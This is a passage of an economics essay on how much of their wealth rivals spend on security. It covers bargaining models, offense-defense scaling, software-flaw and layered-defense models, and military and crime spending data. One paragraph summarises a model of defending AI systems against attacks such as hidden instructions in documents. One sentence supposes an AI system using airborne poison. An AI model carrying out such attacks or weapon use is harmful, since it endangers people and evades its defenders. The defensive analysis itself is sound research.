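They do better if each side gets what it could expect from war plus half of what they save by not fighting. Most standard theories of bargaining predict this rule for the model. A side with winning probability *p* then gets a share of

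*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*)/2.

Only the first part depends on guns. If war would destroy half the butter, an extra gun moves the share by only half as much, so both sides buy fewer. The fraction of resources each spends on guns falls to

*sm*/(*sm* + 1).

The table gives the results at *m* = 1, as percentages of each side's resources.

| Butter that war would destroy | Guns, if they fight or divide by the odds | Guns, if they split the savings | Butter kept after war | Butter kept, divided by the odds | Butter kept, savings split |
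|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 44% | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% | 10% | 50% | 83% |

Neither formula contains the rivals' wealth, so peaceful rivals who grow a thousand times richer keep spending the same share on guns, as in the constant-share view, unless war also becomes more destructive. That share is small when weapons are very destructive. If war would destroy 99% of everything, each side would spend only about 1% on guns.

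Abundance doesn't reduce spending on guns here either. Suppose the rivals split the butter according to their odds of winning a fight, so that guns buy a guaranteed share. The number of guns that gets an owner the most butter is the same whether the owner cares a great deal about the last unit of butter or barely at all. Diminishing returns make people avoid risky fights, but don't stop them from buying guns to get a better settlement.

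The choice of bargaining rule therefore strongly affects how much rivals arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe work by Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, who compared three rules and found that rivals arm more when the rule depends more on what each side would get in a fight. The extra arms left the relative bargaining positions unchanged. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against threats can reduce arming even when no authority enforces them, though they expect guns to remain as a last resort. But a side with an advantage in fighting has no obvious reason to accept a rule that ignores that advantage.

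### When peace costs more than war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that a long future together can make war more attractive to rivals, because a war may end the need for weapons. A long future may also encourage cooperation, since each rival can punish the other for cheating.

Suppose two equal rivals divide an income of 200 in each of two periods, with *m* = 1. A war in the first period would eliminate the loser and destroy 10% of the income in both periods. If the rivals settle now, each gets 100 today. Next period they have to arm again, so each spends 45 on guns and keeps 55. If they fight now, the winner gets 180 in both periods and no longer has to arm. With even odds, each side can expect 90 a period. Compared with settling, war therefore costs each side 10 today but leaves it 35 better off next period. Both sides would rather fight if they value the second period at least 29% as much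 as the first.

The same logic applies to the table. When war would destroy 20%, rivals who split the savings keep 56% of their resources for as long as the rivalry lasts. After one decisive war they would keep 80% on average, because nobody would need guns. In this model, permanent armed peace beats a decisive war only if the war would permanently destroy more than about 38% of output. Both sides would do better still by disarming, but they can't write a binding contract to do that. A set of lecture notes, *The Causes of War*, lists "costs of peace" as a separate cause of war, alongside private information, broken promises and indivisible prizes.

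Fearon returned to these costs in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), which models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms deter conquest and also give them more influence over other disputes. But the more a state spends on arms, the less its peacetime income is worth to it, and the more it would gain by conquering its rival and disarming. The rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival too.

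A simplified example shows how arms spending can lead to more arms spending by making peace less valuable. Suppose the winner of a war gets both sides' incomes, less 20%, and never needs arms again. A state that spends nothing on arms will attack only if its chance of winning is above 62.5%. That threshold falls to about 56% if arms take 10% of its income, and to 50% if they take 20%. When both sides spend more than 20%, at least one of them always prefers war. If both sides cut arms, peace becomes more valuable and smaller arsenals are enough to keep it.

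### Peace without weapons

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, work out when two rivals on their own could go without weapons altogether. They note that 26 of 196 countries have no army, including Costa Rica and Iceland, although seven of the 26 have treaties with a country that protects them.

In the model, each side decides how much to arm and whether to attack, without seeing the other's choice. If neither attacks, each keeps everything it has produced. If either attacks, they fight over the insecure portion *t* of all output, and the war destroys part of what both sides have. If one side is unarmed, the other can secretly make a few guns, attack and win for certain.

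Suppose that a fraction *s* of all output would survive a war, whether or not it was open to seizure. A side that owns *R*ᵢ out of a total of *R* would get *stR* + *s*(1 − *t*)*R*ᵢ from a secret attack, compared with *R*ᵢ from peace. It prefers peace if its share of the total is at least

*st* / (1 − *s*(1 − *t*)).

Unarmed peace is stable only if each side owns at least this threshold share. Two sides can't both own more than half, so a stable unarmed peace requires that war would destroy at least *t*/(1 + *t*) of output, where *t* is the insecure share. That minimum is half of output if everything is insecure and about 9% if only a tenth is. If war destroys nothing, unarmed peace can't be stable between rivals with any insecure wealth.

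The requirement that both sides own enough is a serious problem for very unequal rivals. If a tenth of output is insecure and war would destroy 20%, the poorer side needs about 29% of the total for peace to be stable. A side with only 1% has too little to lose from war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos show that the richer side can sometimes make peace stable by giving away some of its wealth in advance. If the poorer side starts with 1 of 100 units, the richer side would have to give away nearly 28 of its 99, leaving it with about 71. It could expect 75 by arming and fighting, so it would choose war. If war would destroy half of everything, the required gift would be only about 8 units, and the richer side would much rather give that than fight.

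These conditions are strict because the model allows a surprise attack that cannot be answered. Inspections that revealed a build-up in time would make unarmed peace easier. A small existing arsenal would also make peace easier, though the peace would no longer be unarmed. Either would require some security spending, but perhaps much less than the shares in the table.

### Paying the reckless

A bargain can avoid all waste and still go badly for one side. Wei Dai illustrated this with a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win and both may lose. A gets 3 if it wins, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 if it wins and 0 otherwise. A would therefore rather see B win than have both lose, while B cares only about winning.

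A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, in which case B wins, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

On its turn, B would press the button, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A can foresee this, so it knows that passing would give it 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. If A pressed first, it would get 1.8, and if it surrendered, it would get 2. So A surrenders, nobody presses the button, and B gets everything it wanted.

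Nothing is destroyed in this outcome, and no other outcome would be better for both players. But A can't copy B's strategy, because B would actually press the button and A would rather surrender than press it. A's concern for the world puts it at a disadvantage. If A valued B's victory at only 1.5, it would press the button, and B could no longer win by being reckless.

Even the efficiency depends on the order of moves. If B moved first and passed, A would also pass, since an even chance of either side winning is worth 2.5 to A. That would give B only 1.5, so B presses instead, and there is a 40% chance that both lose. The cautious player avoids disaster in the original game only because it can surrender in time.

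In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines a starker case, in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal.

If the majority pays, the deadweight loss is zero and the security share may be close to zero too. Total wealth is still 100 units, but the majority has 50 of them instead of 99, and the minority is fifty times richer. By the majority's values, this is about as bad as burning half its wealth. A low security share therefore doesn't show that competition has cost the majority little, because much of its wealth may have gone to whoever was most willing to destroy the rest.

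Greenblatt thinks such cases are exceptions. If people solve the alignment problem, he expects the competition for long-run resources to be mostly unit-sum, apart from a few dangers such as vacuum decay. He also expects negotiation to be fairly easy, because few parties will have locust values. Wei Dai replied that negotiation is easy in the button game too, and the cautious player still loses. Wei Dai seems right about who gets what, but how much that matters depends on how many parties can credibly threaten a disaster, and Greenblatt may be right that there will be few. Christiano also doubts that recklessness is a major source of accidents, since it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose.

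### Refusing threats

The usual reply to extortion is a policy of never giving in. In Christiano's example, the minority would lose its own 1% and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. If it knows that the majority will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat. Similarly, Fearon writes that a small nation may fight a losing war against a large one, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

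A refusal to pay works only if the other side believes it before committing to the threat. Once the minority has built a device that will go off unless the minority gets half, the majority must choose between keeping 50 units for certain and gambling to keep 99. Paying is better if the majority thinks the device has more than about a 49% chance of going off when it refuses. Smaller demands are harder to resist. If the minority asks for only 10 units in total, paying is better once that chance exceeds about 9%.

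Technology that lets rivals make credible promises to disarm could also let an extortionist make credible threats of destruction. Each side would then want to commit before the other, and if both committed to incompatible positions at the same time, the disaster they had both threatened would happen.

Threats are also hard to define. In Fearon's $100 example, each state gets at least $30 because it could otherwise go to war. A side that refused every offer backed by force would have to refuse that settlement too, and fight. A workable policy would have to single out threats that the other side makes only to extract concessions and would not otherwise want to carry out. Rivals may disagree about which threats those are, and each has an incentive to present its own demands as ordinary bargaining.

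No policy of refusal deters someone who wants the destruction itself. Against such a party, the majority has to fall back on Christiano's other suggestion, stopping the minority from doing harm. That means paying for inspections, guards and defenses for as long as anybody might be able to build the device.

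## Whether defense gets easier when both sides spend more

The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to succeed. If it takes $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in favor of defense. The constant-share view depends on this ratio staying the same as both sides grow richer. If higher spending on both sides favors defense, the security share can fall, and if it favors offense, the share may have to rise.

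### A hard thing to measure

The offense-defense balance varies between conflicts, depending on who is fighting whom, over what, and with which weapons. For centuries, France and Germany could invade each other more easily than either could invade Britain, because of the English Channel. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, include in the balance everything except the size of the forces that affects an attacker's chances, such as tactics, terrain and morale. Some of these factors can help either side. The Mongols' threat to massacre anyone who resisted made some opponents surrender without a fight, but the Mamluks of Egypt concluded that they had nothing to lose and destroyed a Mongol army in 1260.

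Leaders often misjudge the balance between offense and defense. Japan invaded Korea in 1592, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Each expected a quick victory but got years of attrition. Analysts' attempts to forecast shifts in the balance have often failed too, according to the defense website War on the Rocks.

Fearon has proposed judging the balance between offense and defense by how wars unfold. Long wars of attrition between equal opponents suggest that defense was strong, and short, decisive wars suggest that offense was. This method works only in hindsight and doesn't predict how often wars will start. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), a draft paper, Fearon argued that war has historically been less common when offense was stronger, contrary to the conventional view. One possible reason is that strong offense makes the outcome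 of a war less predictable, which can deter cautious leaders.

### Holding the ratio and raising the stakes

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe pointed out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that the usual definition of the balance assumes an attacker needs the same ratio of spending to win, however much both sides spend. If an attacker's $3 million is just enough to beat a defender's $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. But a country that walls off half its border gains little, because an attacker can walk around the wall. With twice the money, it can close the gap. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it.

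Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore describe a conflict by a function *F*(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect after spending *A* against a defender who has spent *D*. The balance can then be measured by how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of spending, such as one to one, or by the ratio the attacker needs for a fixed amount of success. Both measures can change as *D* grows. In the models they examine most closely, growth in spending at first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

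In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at as few points as it can.

If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker breaks through at two points and gets 1.2 through. It also gets 1.2 through with three units each, but only 0.8 with four and nothing with five. A defender with five units is safe even from a much larger army, because only one attacking unit fits at each point and half a unit can hold it off.

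The idea goes back to the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who argued in 1960 that defenders need a certain density of troops to leave no weak points along a front. A later model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, shows the same rise and fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to the Normandy landings. The Allies spread false information about where they would land, which forced the German army to guard many beaches. Even so, the Allies ran short of room on one of the beaches where they landed. The Germans could have held every likely beach if both sides had had much larger forces, while the Allies could not have landed enough troops to advance if both forces had been much smaller.

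### Ten flaws in a program

The software model concerns *zero days*, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The two sides search independently, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. An attacker who spends *A* finds *A* flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction (10 − *D*)/10 of them, so the expected number of usable flaws is

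*A* × (10 − *D*)/10.

| Effort of each side | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Attacker effort needed for one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | impossible |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's work hardly hinders the attacker. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that this was the normal situation, and that defenders gained little from looking for flaws. The model's results in the first rows of the table match his argument. But once the defender has found most of the flaws, nearly everything the attacker finds is already useless.

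But the average number of usable flaws makes the defender look safer than it is, because many attackers need only one way in. When each side spends nine units of effort, one flaw is left, and the attacker has a 90% chance of having found it. The attacker had the same chance of a way in when each side spent one unit. If one flaw is enough to do all the damage, the defender gets almost no benefit until it has found every flaw.

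### What would break the result

The rise and fall happens only if the defender can eventually guard every point of attack and a fully guarded point is safe. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets past hits a ship. With one interceptor per missile, an average of four missiles out of eight get through, or 400 out of 800. To let only one through on average, the defender needs three interceptors for each of eight missiles, but ten for each of 1,024. A wall of interceptors could in principle close off every path, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They consider a wall of defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, more plausible but far from certain.

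The software result also holds only if no new flaws appear. The number of flaws is finite only for a fixed system, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, and most systems keep changing. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) adds a stream of new flaws to the model. If ten arrive each month and searchers find hidden flaws at a rate of 50% a month, the number of hidden flaws settles at 20, because at that level searchers find ten a month. Doubling the search rate cuts the number to ten. More searching never brings it to zero, so the system never reaches the safe state in the last row of the table.

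Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved a similar result for attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document. They assume that every unblocked attack has at least a fixed minimum chance of being found in each round of testing, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. Under these assumptions, a defender facing a fixed list of possible attacks eventually blocks all of them. If the list keeps growing, for instance because the system accepts ever longer conversations, the defender still eventually blocks each attack, but there may always be some it hasn't blocked yet.

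If no new flaws appear, their bound on the time needed to fix every flaw grows slowly with the number of flaws. With a 1% chance of finding each flaw per round, 1,152 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having fixed a thousand flaws, and 1,843 rounds are enough for a million. But keeping that 1% chance across a system a thousand times larger probably takes much more work per round, so the total work may still grow quickly.

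Evidence is mixed on whether real programs run out of flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a study by Ozment and Schechter of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security audits. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in its original code less and less often, but half of those flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years. Rescorla's data on two web servers showed a roughly steady rate of discovery, with no sign of depletion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, still calls the question open. Most of the evidence predates AI systems that search for flaws.

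Defenders can also add layers of defense rather than fix every flaw. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target protected by several independent layers. If each layer fails against a given attack with probability *p*, the attack gets through all *n* layers with probability *p*^*n*. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attacks gets through is about 0.1%. Keeping the chance at about that level against five million attacks takes 27 such layers, because the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attacks.

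This is encouraging for defenders, but it holds only if the layers don't share a weakness and attackers don't learn from failed attempts. In Lohn's extreme case, an attacker fails once against each layer and beats it on the next try, getting through ten layers in 20 attempts. The defender then has to detect attackers before they get past every layer. With 15 layers that take 20 attempts each and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, fewer than 5% of defenders facing 100,000 such attackers would be breached.

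Bono (2026) is less optimistic in *The Adversarial Discount*. In his contest model, a defender with many points of attack spreads its budget among them, so the protection at each one approaches zero as the number of points grows. The defender avoids this if a warning at one point helps it detect attacks at all the others. With full sharing, the number of points no longer matters. Companies would have to share warnings with one another to get the whole benefit, but each would rather receive them than pay to produce them.

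### Why a middling balance is the worst

It seems obvious that the easier attack becomes, the worse off everybody is. Bressler and colleagues argue that this is true only up to a point. They extend Fearon's 2018 model of two arming states. If the attacker has *a* guns and the defender has *d*, the attacker wins with probability

*ba* / (*ba* + *d*),

where *b* is the attacker's advantage. At *b* = 1/3, the attacker needs three times as many guns as the defender for an even chance.

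When defense is strong, a few guns deter an attack. Suppose each state has an income of 100 a year and values each year's income 20% less than the year before's. The winner of a war takes the loser's income from the following year on and never needs guns again, but bears costs of 60 a year forever. With these invented numbers, the model's condition for peace requires each state to spend about 2.4% of its income on arms at *b* = 1/3, 4.2% at *b* = 1/2 and 16% at *b* = 0.8. Above 0.8, no level of arms can preserve peace, because armed peace is too costly.

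Near *b* = 1, the states go to war, and the war is especially costly. An extra gun improves the odds most when neither attack nor defense has an advantage, so both sides arm as heavily as they can. At *b* = 10, an extra gun improves the odds only a third as much, because striking first matters more than having the larger army. Wars near *b* = 1 also last longer. The model treats a war as a series of operations, each ending in stalemate with probability 1/(*b* + 1), so a war takes two operations on average at *b* = 1 but only 1.1 at *b* = 10.

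The two states' combined welfare is therefore U-shaped. It is highest when defense is very strong, lowest in the middle, and somewhat higher when offense is very strong. Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the right-hand side of the U. In 1805 he attacked Austria with the 210,000 men he had, crossing rich farmland that could feed them, and won in just over two months. Russia was harder to invade, so he assembled 685,000 men before attacking in 1812, and he lost most of them.

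Very strong offense can also end a rivalry for good. For more than a century, Japan's warlords could not take and hold one another's castles. Siege cannon and permanent armies made it possible to conquer and unify the country in the late 1500s, and over 250 years of peace followed unification.

This part of the result is the least comforting for owners, because security spending falls only when one owner is left, and the model counts the loser's payoff as zero. Bressler and colleagues prefer a voluntary federation, which would save the same spending without a war. The right-hand side of the U also disappears if the winner would lose more in a war than it would gain, as might happen when both sides have nuclear weapons, because neither side then attacks even if it is certain to win.

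### One attacker and one defender

*The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) gives the two sides of the guns-and-butter model different roles. The attacker always keeps its own butter and also gets the defender's if it wins, while the defender can at best keep its own. The contest follows the ratio form with decisiveness 1.

If guns cost both sides the same and the defender has 100 units of wealth, the model's conditions for each side's best choice imply that the defender spends about 28 units on guns and the attacker about 17. (The paper's printed formula gives 31 for the attacker, which doesn't satisfy those conditions.) The defender then keeps its butter 62% of the time. As long as the attacker has more than 17 units, its wealth doesn't affect these numbers, because only the defender's butter is at stake.

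If the attacker also has 100 units, the two sides together spend 22% of all resources on guns, compared with 50% if each could rob the other. Much of this drop comes from putting less wealth at risk, since the earlier formula gives a similar share, 25%, when half of everybody's butter is insecure.

Defenders may arm more heavily than attackers. Earlier laboratory studies attributed this to loss aversion, but Chowdhury and Topolyan show that it can happen without loss aversion. A defender's guns protect everything it has, so in their model it buys more guns than the attacker unless guns cost it more than twice as much as they cost the attacker. They cite Ukraine, which spent 34% of its GDP on its military in 2024, while Russia spent 7.1%. But Russia still spent more than twice as many dollars, which weakens the example.

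Cheaper defense reduces waste on both sides. If guns cost the defender a tenth of what they cost the attacker, total spending falls from 45% of the defender's wealth to about 15%. If they cost a hundredth, it falls to about 2%. The attacker spends less because it has little hope of winning. This is a simple example of defense dominance, and it holds at any level of wealth as long as the cost ratio stays the same.

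An attacker with less than about 17% of the defender's wealth spends everything it has on guns, like a bandit or a hacker who produces nothing else. If the attacker has 1 unit and the defender has 99, the attacker spends 1 on guns and the defender spends 9. These amounts are the same as in the earlier example, where everything was open to seizure, because the attacker has no butter for the defender to take.

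### Has the balance changed much?

These models allow large shifts in the balance, but Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that such shifts are rare in practice. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population killed in conflicts since 1400. The share varies widely from year to year but has no clear long-run trend, despite gunpowder, aircraft and nuclear weapons. He suggests the balance is stable because attackers are usually defenders too, so whoever invents a new weapon soon needs protection against copies of it.

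In his reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe mainly objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Strong offense may bring more wars, but strong defense can bring longer ones, as in the First World War, so either could produce the same death toll. He thinks changes in territory would be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. O'Keefe is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%.

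O'Keefe adds that an average over centuries doesn't help a society that a rival conquered during a brief period of advantage. An AI system could also use weapons it needs no defense against, such as airborne poison, in which case Tabarrok's reason for stability would not apply. O'Keefe also notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. A commenter offered another explanation, which is that the world wars involved much of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but barely affected the world total.

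O'Keefe is right about the main point. Military history also offers many apparent shifts in the balance between attack and defense, which NDU Press (2021) describes as constantly changing for social, economic and political reasons as well as technical ones. The death rate has another defect as a measure of the security share: if a new weapon makes attack easier and defenders buy more protection in response, deaths may not rise, and the whole effect may appear in defenders' budgets. The security share could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same while the line on Tabarrok's graph remained flat.

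### From the balance to the security share

A shift toward defense lowers the share of wealth spent on security only if the cost of adequate protection grows more slowly than wealth. In the invasion model, five units of troops make the border safe however rich the two sides become. Whether this lowers the share depends on how the border's length changes as wealth grows. If a country grows a hundredfold in area and keeps its shape, its border becomes only ten times as long, so the cost of guarding it falls relative to the land inside. If its wealth is instead spread over a hundred separate islands, it needs a hundred times as many guards as it would for one.

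The table gives rough calculations from the models for rivals who become a thousand times richer. Unless noted otherwise, each gun, layer or search costs the same as before.

| Model | What happens as wealth grows | Security share compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | The border stays the same | Falls to a thousandth |
| Invasion | The number of points to guard grows as fast as wealth | Level |
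| Software flaws | The defender finds every flaw in a fixed set of programs | Falls to a thousandth |
| Software flaws | The flaws and the cost of finding them grow as fast as wealth | Level |
| Layered defense | A thousand times as many attacks on one target | Falls to about a five-hundredth |
| Layered defense | The same, but each layer also costs a thousand times as much | Nearly doubles |
| Missile defense | 8,000 missiles instead of 8, with one hit still the limit | Rises more than fourfold |
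| Many points of attack (Bono) | Points multiply without shared warnings | Rises if the defender keeps each one as safe as before |
| Two states (Bressler and colleagues) | The attacker's advantage stays the same | Level |
| Attacker and defender | Both grow equally | Level |
| Attacker and defender | Only the defender grows, from 99 units against 1 | Falls to about a thirtieth |

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result therefore supports the view that protection stays cheap only where the number of things to guard grows more slowly than wealth. That condition plausibly holds for a vault whose contents gain value, and for a program that serves more customers without much new code. It is less likely to hold for an owner who gets richer by acquiring more buildings, machines or star systems, even if distance makes each star system cheap to defend. Such an owner would probably spend a constant share of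 wealth on protection, though that share may be low if defense is strong.

The security share is most likely to rise where a single successful attack can destroy everything and the defender can't block every path of attack. In the missile example, the defender could keep three interceptors per missile if it could accept a thousand hits on a fleet a thousand times as large, and its security share would stay level. It needs 13 per missile only because it still can't accept more than one hit.

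## What countries and households have actually spent on security

World military spending has more than tripled since 1960, after inflation, but output has grown faster. The military share of world output fell from roughly 6% in the early 1960s to a little over 2% around 2000, and has risen slowly since. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the standard source for these figures, counted $2,887 billion of military spending in 2025 (SIPRI, 2026). That is $352 per person and 2.5% of output, the highest share since 2009.

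These figures allow a rough estimate of *e* in the formula *S* = *cW*^*e*. Security's share falls as the world gets richer if *e* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. World output grew between eight- and ninefold from 1960 to 2025, which gives an *e* of about 0.6. From 2016 to 2025, though, spending rose 41% and the share went from 2.2% to 2.5%, which gives an *e* of about 1.6. (SIPRI rounds the shares, so the true value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.) A world a hundred times richer would spend 0.4% of its output on the military if *e* were 0.6, and 40% if it were 1.6. The estimate depends so heavily on the starting year that it is of little use without knowing why budgets changed.

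### Old wars and old budgets

The American share has varied much more. Military spending took about 37% of US output at the peak of the Second World War, 14% in 1953 during the Korean War, 9% in 1968 during the Vietnam War, 6% in the mid-1980s and 3% at the end of the 1990s. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan pushed it back to nearly 5%, and in 2025 it was 3.1%. Each peak was lower than the one before, but output grew almost fivefold between 1953 and 2000, so the country spent about as much in real terms in 2000, in peacetime, as it had in 1953.

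The decline looks steeper as a share of government budgets. Defense makes up 13% of the US federal budget, its lowest share since the Second World War, according to Pringle (2026), *America's defense budget is being squeezed to its lowest share*. Much of that drop comes from the growth of pensions, health care and interest payments. Early modern states had few such commitments. Eighteenth-century Britain spent three quarters of its budget or more on the army, the navy and debts from earlier wars. But it collected only about a tenth of national income in taxes, so its military spending was roughly 8% of output, compared with 2.4% today. Britain was at war for about half of that period, and the share was higher in years when it borrowed heavily.

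Eight percent was also a heavier burden then than it would be today, because most people produced little more than they needed to live on. A state can take only what is left over, so if subsistence took half of all output, the military took about a sixth of the rest.

### Wealth or threat

The falling share could mean that rich countries need proportionally less protection, or that recent decades were unusually safe. SIPRI's figures for individual countries help distinguish between these explanations.

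| Country | Real change in military spending, 2016–2025 | Share of output, 2016 | Share of output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| India | +39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Japan | +61% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Switzerland | +29% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Germany | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Poland | +207% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Russia | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Ukraine | +1,501% | 3.7% | 40% |

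China is the clearest case of a country spending a constant share of its economy on the military. Its military budget has grown for 31 years in a row, but so has its economy, and the share has hardly moved in a decade. Growing wealth can't explain the rise in military spending in Europe. Germany's economy barely grew in these years, yet its military spending more than doubled, mostly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

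Comparisons between countries show the same pattern. Switzerland is about seven times as rich per person as Mexico, yet they spend nearly the same share of GDP on defense, 0.8% in Switzerland and 0.7% in Mexico. Norway is about as rich as Switzerland but borders Russia, and it spends 3.3%. Within NATO, spending also rises toward the east. The alliance's estimates for 2026 are 5.33% for Lithuania, 5.1% for Estonia, 4.92% for Latvia and 4.68% for Poland, compared with 2% to 2.1% for Belgium, Portugal and Italy (Bayer, 2026, *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP*).

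Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, measured how the threat of conflict affected military spending in 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. They estimated the chance that each pair of countries would have a fatal military dispute in a given year, based on conditions such as distance, relative power, trade and democracy. They then added up each country's risks from all its possible opponents. One extra percentage point in that total was associated with about 3% more military spending, after controlling for national output, arms races, actual fighting, the spending of friendly countries and political system.

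If that relation holds over larger changes, ten extra points of risk raise spending by about a third, and about 23 points double it. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't infer the threat from the budget that the threat is meant to explain. But it can't fully rule out that spending also raises risk, since a country that arms may alarm its neighbors.

In *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending*, Caruso and Xiang review studies that link higher military budgets to long-standing rivalries, such as that between Greece and Turkey. They also analyze all states from 1886 to 1989 and find that wars ending in stalemate raised military spending. They explain this with a guns-and-butter model in which arming makes a ruinous stalemate less likely. But in the model, rich rivals arm only slightly more as a result. Two sides with 10 units each spend 5.2 on guns instead of 5, and two sides with 1,000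 each spend 500.25 instead of 500. So the model doesn't give richer rivals a reason to spend a larger share.

Military spending depends on politics as well as threat. Several of the studies that Caruso and Xiang review find that democracies spend less on their militaries, perhaps because more groups compete for public money. Outside war years, British military spending fell relative to spending on social services between 1890 and 1966. Rich countries are more often democracies, so a difference in military spending between rich and poor countries may be partly due to democracy rather than wealth.

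The US administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defense in 2027, about 4.9% of 2025 output, partly to refill stockpiles after the war with Iran. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey 2026) reports that officials are now planning for about $1.1 trillion, or about 3.6%. Brookings' *In a dangerous world, defense spending will be squeezed* (2026) argues that the budget has little room for an increase even though threats are multiplying.

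### NATO's five percent

NATO's new target is the largest planned increase in military spending as a share of output since the Cold War. In 2025 members agreed to spend 5% of output by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core needs such as troops and weapons and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as protecting networks and infrastructure. Spain negotiated an exemption.

Spending on the core part has risen fast. By NATO's count, the European members and Canada went from 1.4% of GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025, and Bayer reports a projected 2.53% for 2026. They have nine years to add the remaining percentage point. Members were slower to meet the earlier 2% target. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that 3 of 27 members met it in 2014, 7 of 29 in 2022, and all 31 members with armed forces in 2025. Since the target existed throughout, the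 invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection probably did more to raise spending than the promise did.

NATO countries together spent 2.77% of their GDP on defense in 2025, according to Al-Monitor (2026). They produce about half of the world's output. If they all reached 3.5% and other countries kept their shares the same, the world share would rise from 2.5% to about 2.9%. It would rise further if Russia and China responded by spending more.

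Some of the reported increase may not be real. SIPRI finds that just 23 of NATO's 32 members spent at least 2% of GDP in 2025, and warns that the 1.5% category is vague enough to allow creative accounting. Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily, which isn't security spending because people would want it even if Russia posed no threat. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research center, notes that NATO's official figures don't track the 1.5% category.

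### Police, locks and guards

Military budgets don't include spending on protection from fellow citizens. American state and local governments spent $274 billion on police, courts and prisons in 2021, according to the Economic Strategy Group (2024), and the federal government spends another $58 billion a year. Together that is about 1.4% of US output, and private precautions probably take a larger share.

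In *The Cost of Crime*, Anderson (2011) tried to add up the costs Americans would avoid if everyone obeyed the law. He grouped them into goods and services that people buy only because of crime, lost time, risks to life and health, and transfers from victims to criminals. Police cost $113 billion a year, prisons $81 billion, and state and local criminal cases $42 billion. Locking and unlocking doors took $164 billion worth of people's time. That is less than $2 a day per adult, or about six minutes at $20 an hour, though people might not have earned that much in those minutes.

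Anderson's total, excluding transfers, was $1.7 trillion, about 11% of output. The police, prisons and courts he lists add up to $236 billion (1.6% of output), and his figures for private vigilance to about $480 billion (another 3%). His method lets readers leave out items they don't accept, which is useful here because only some of the items are security spending.

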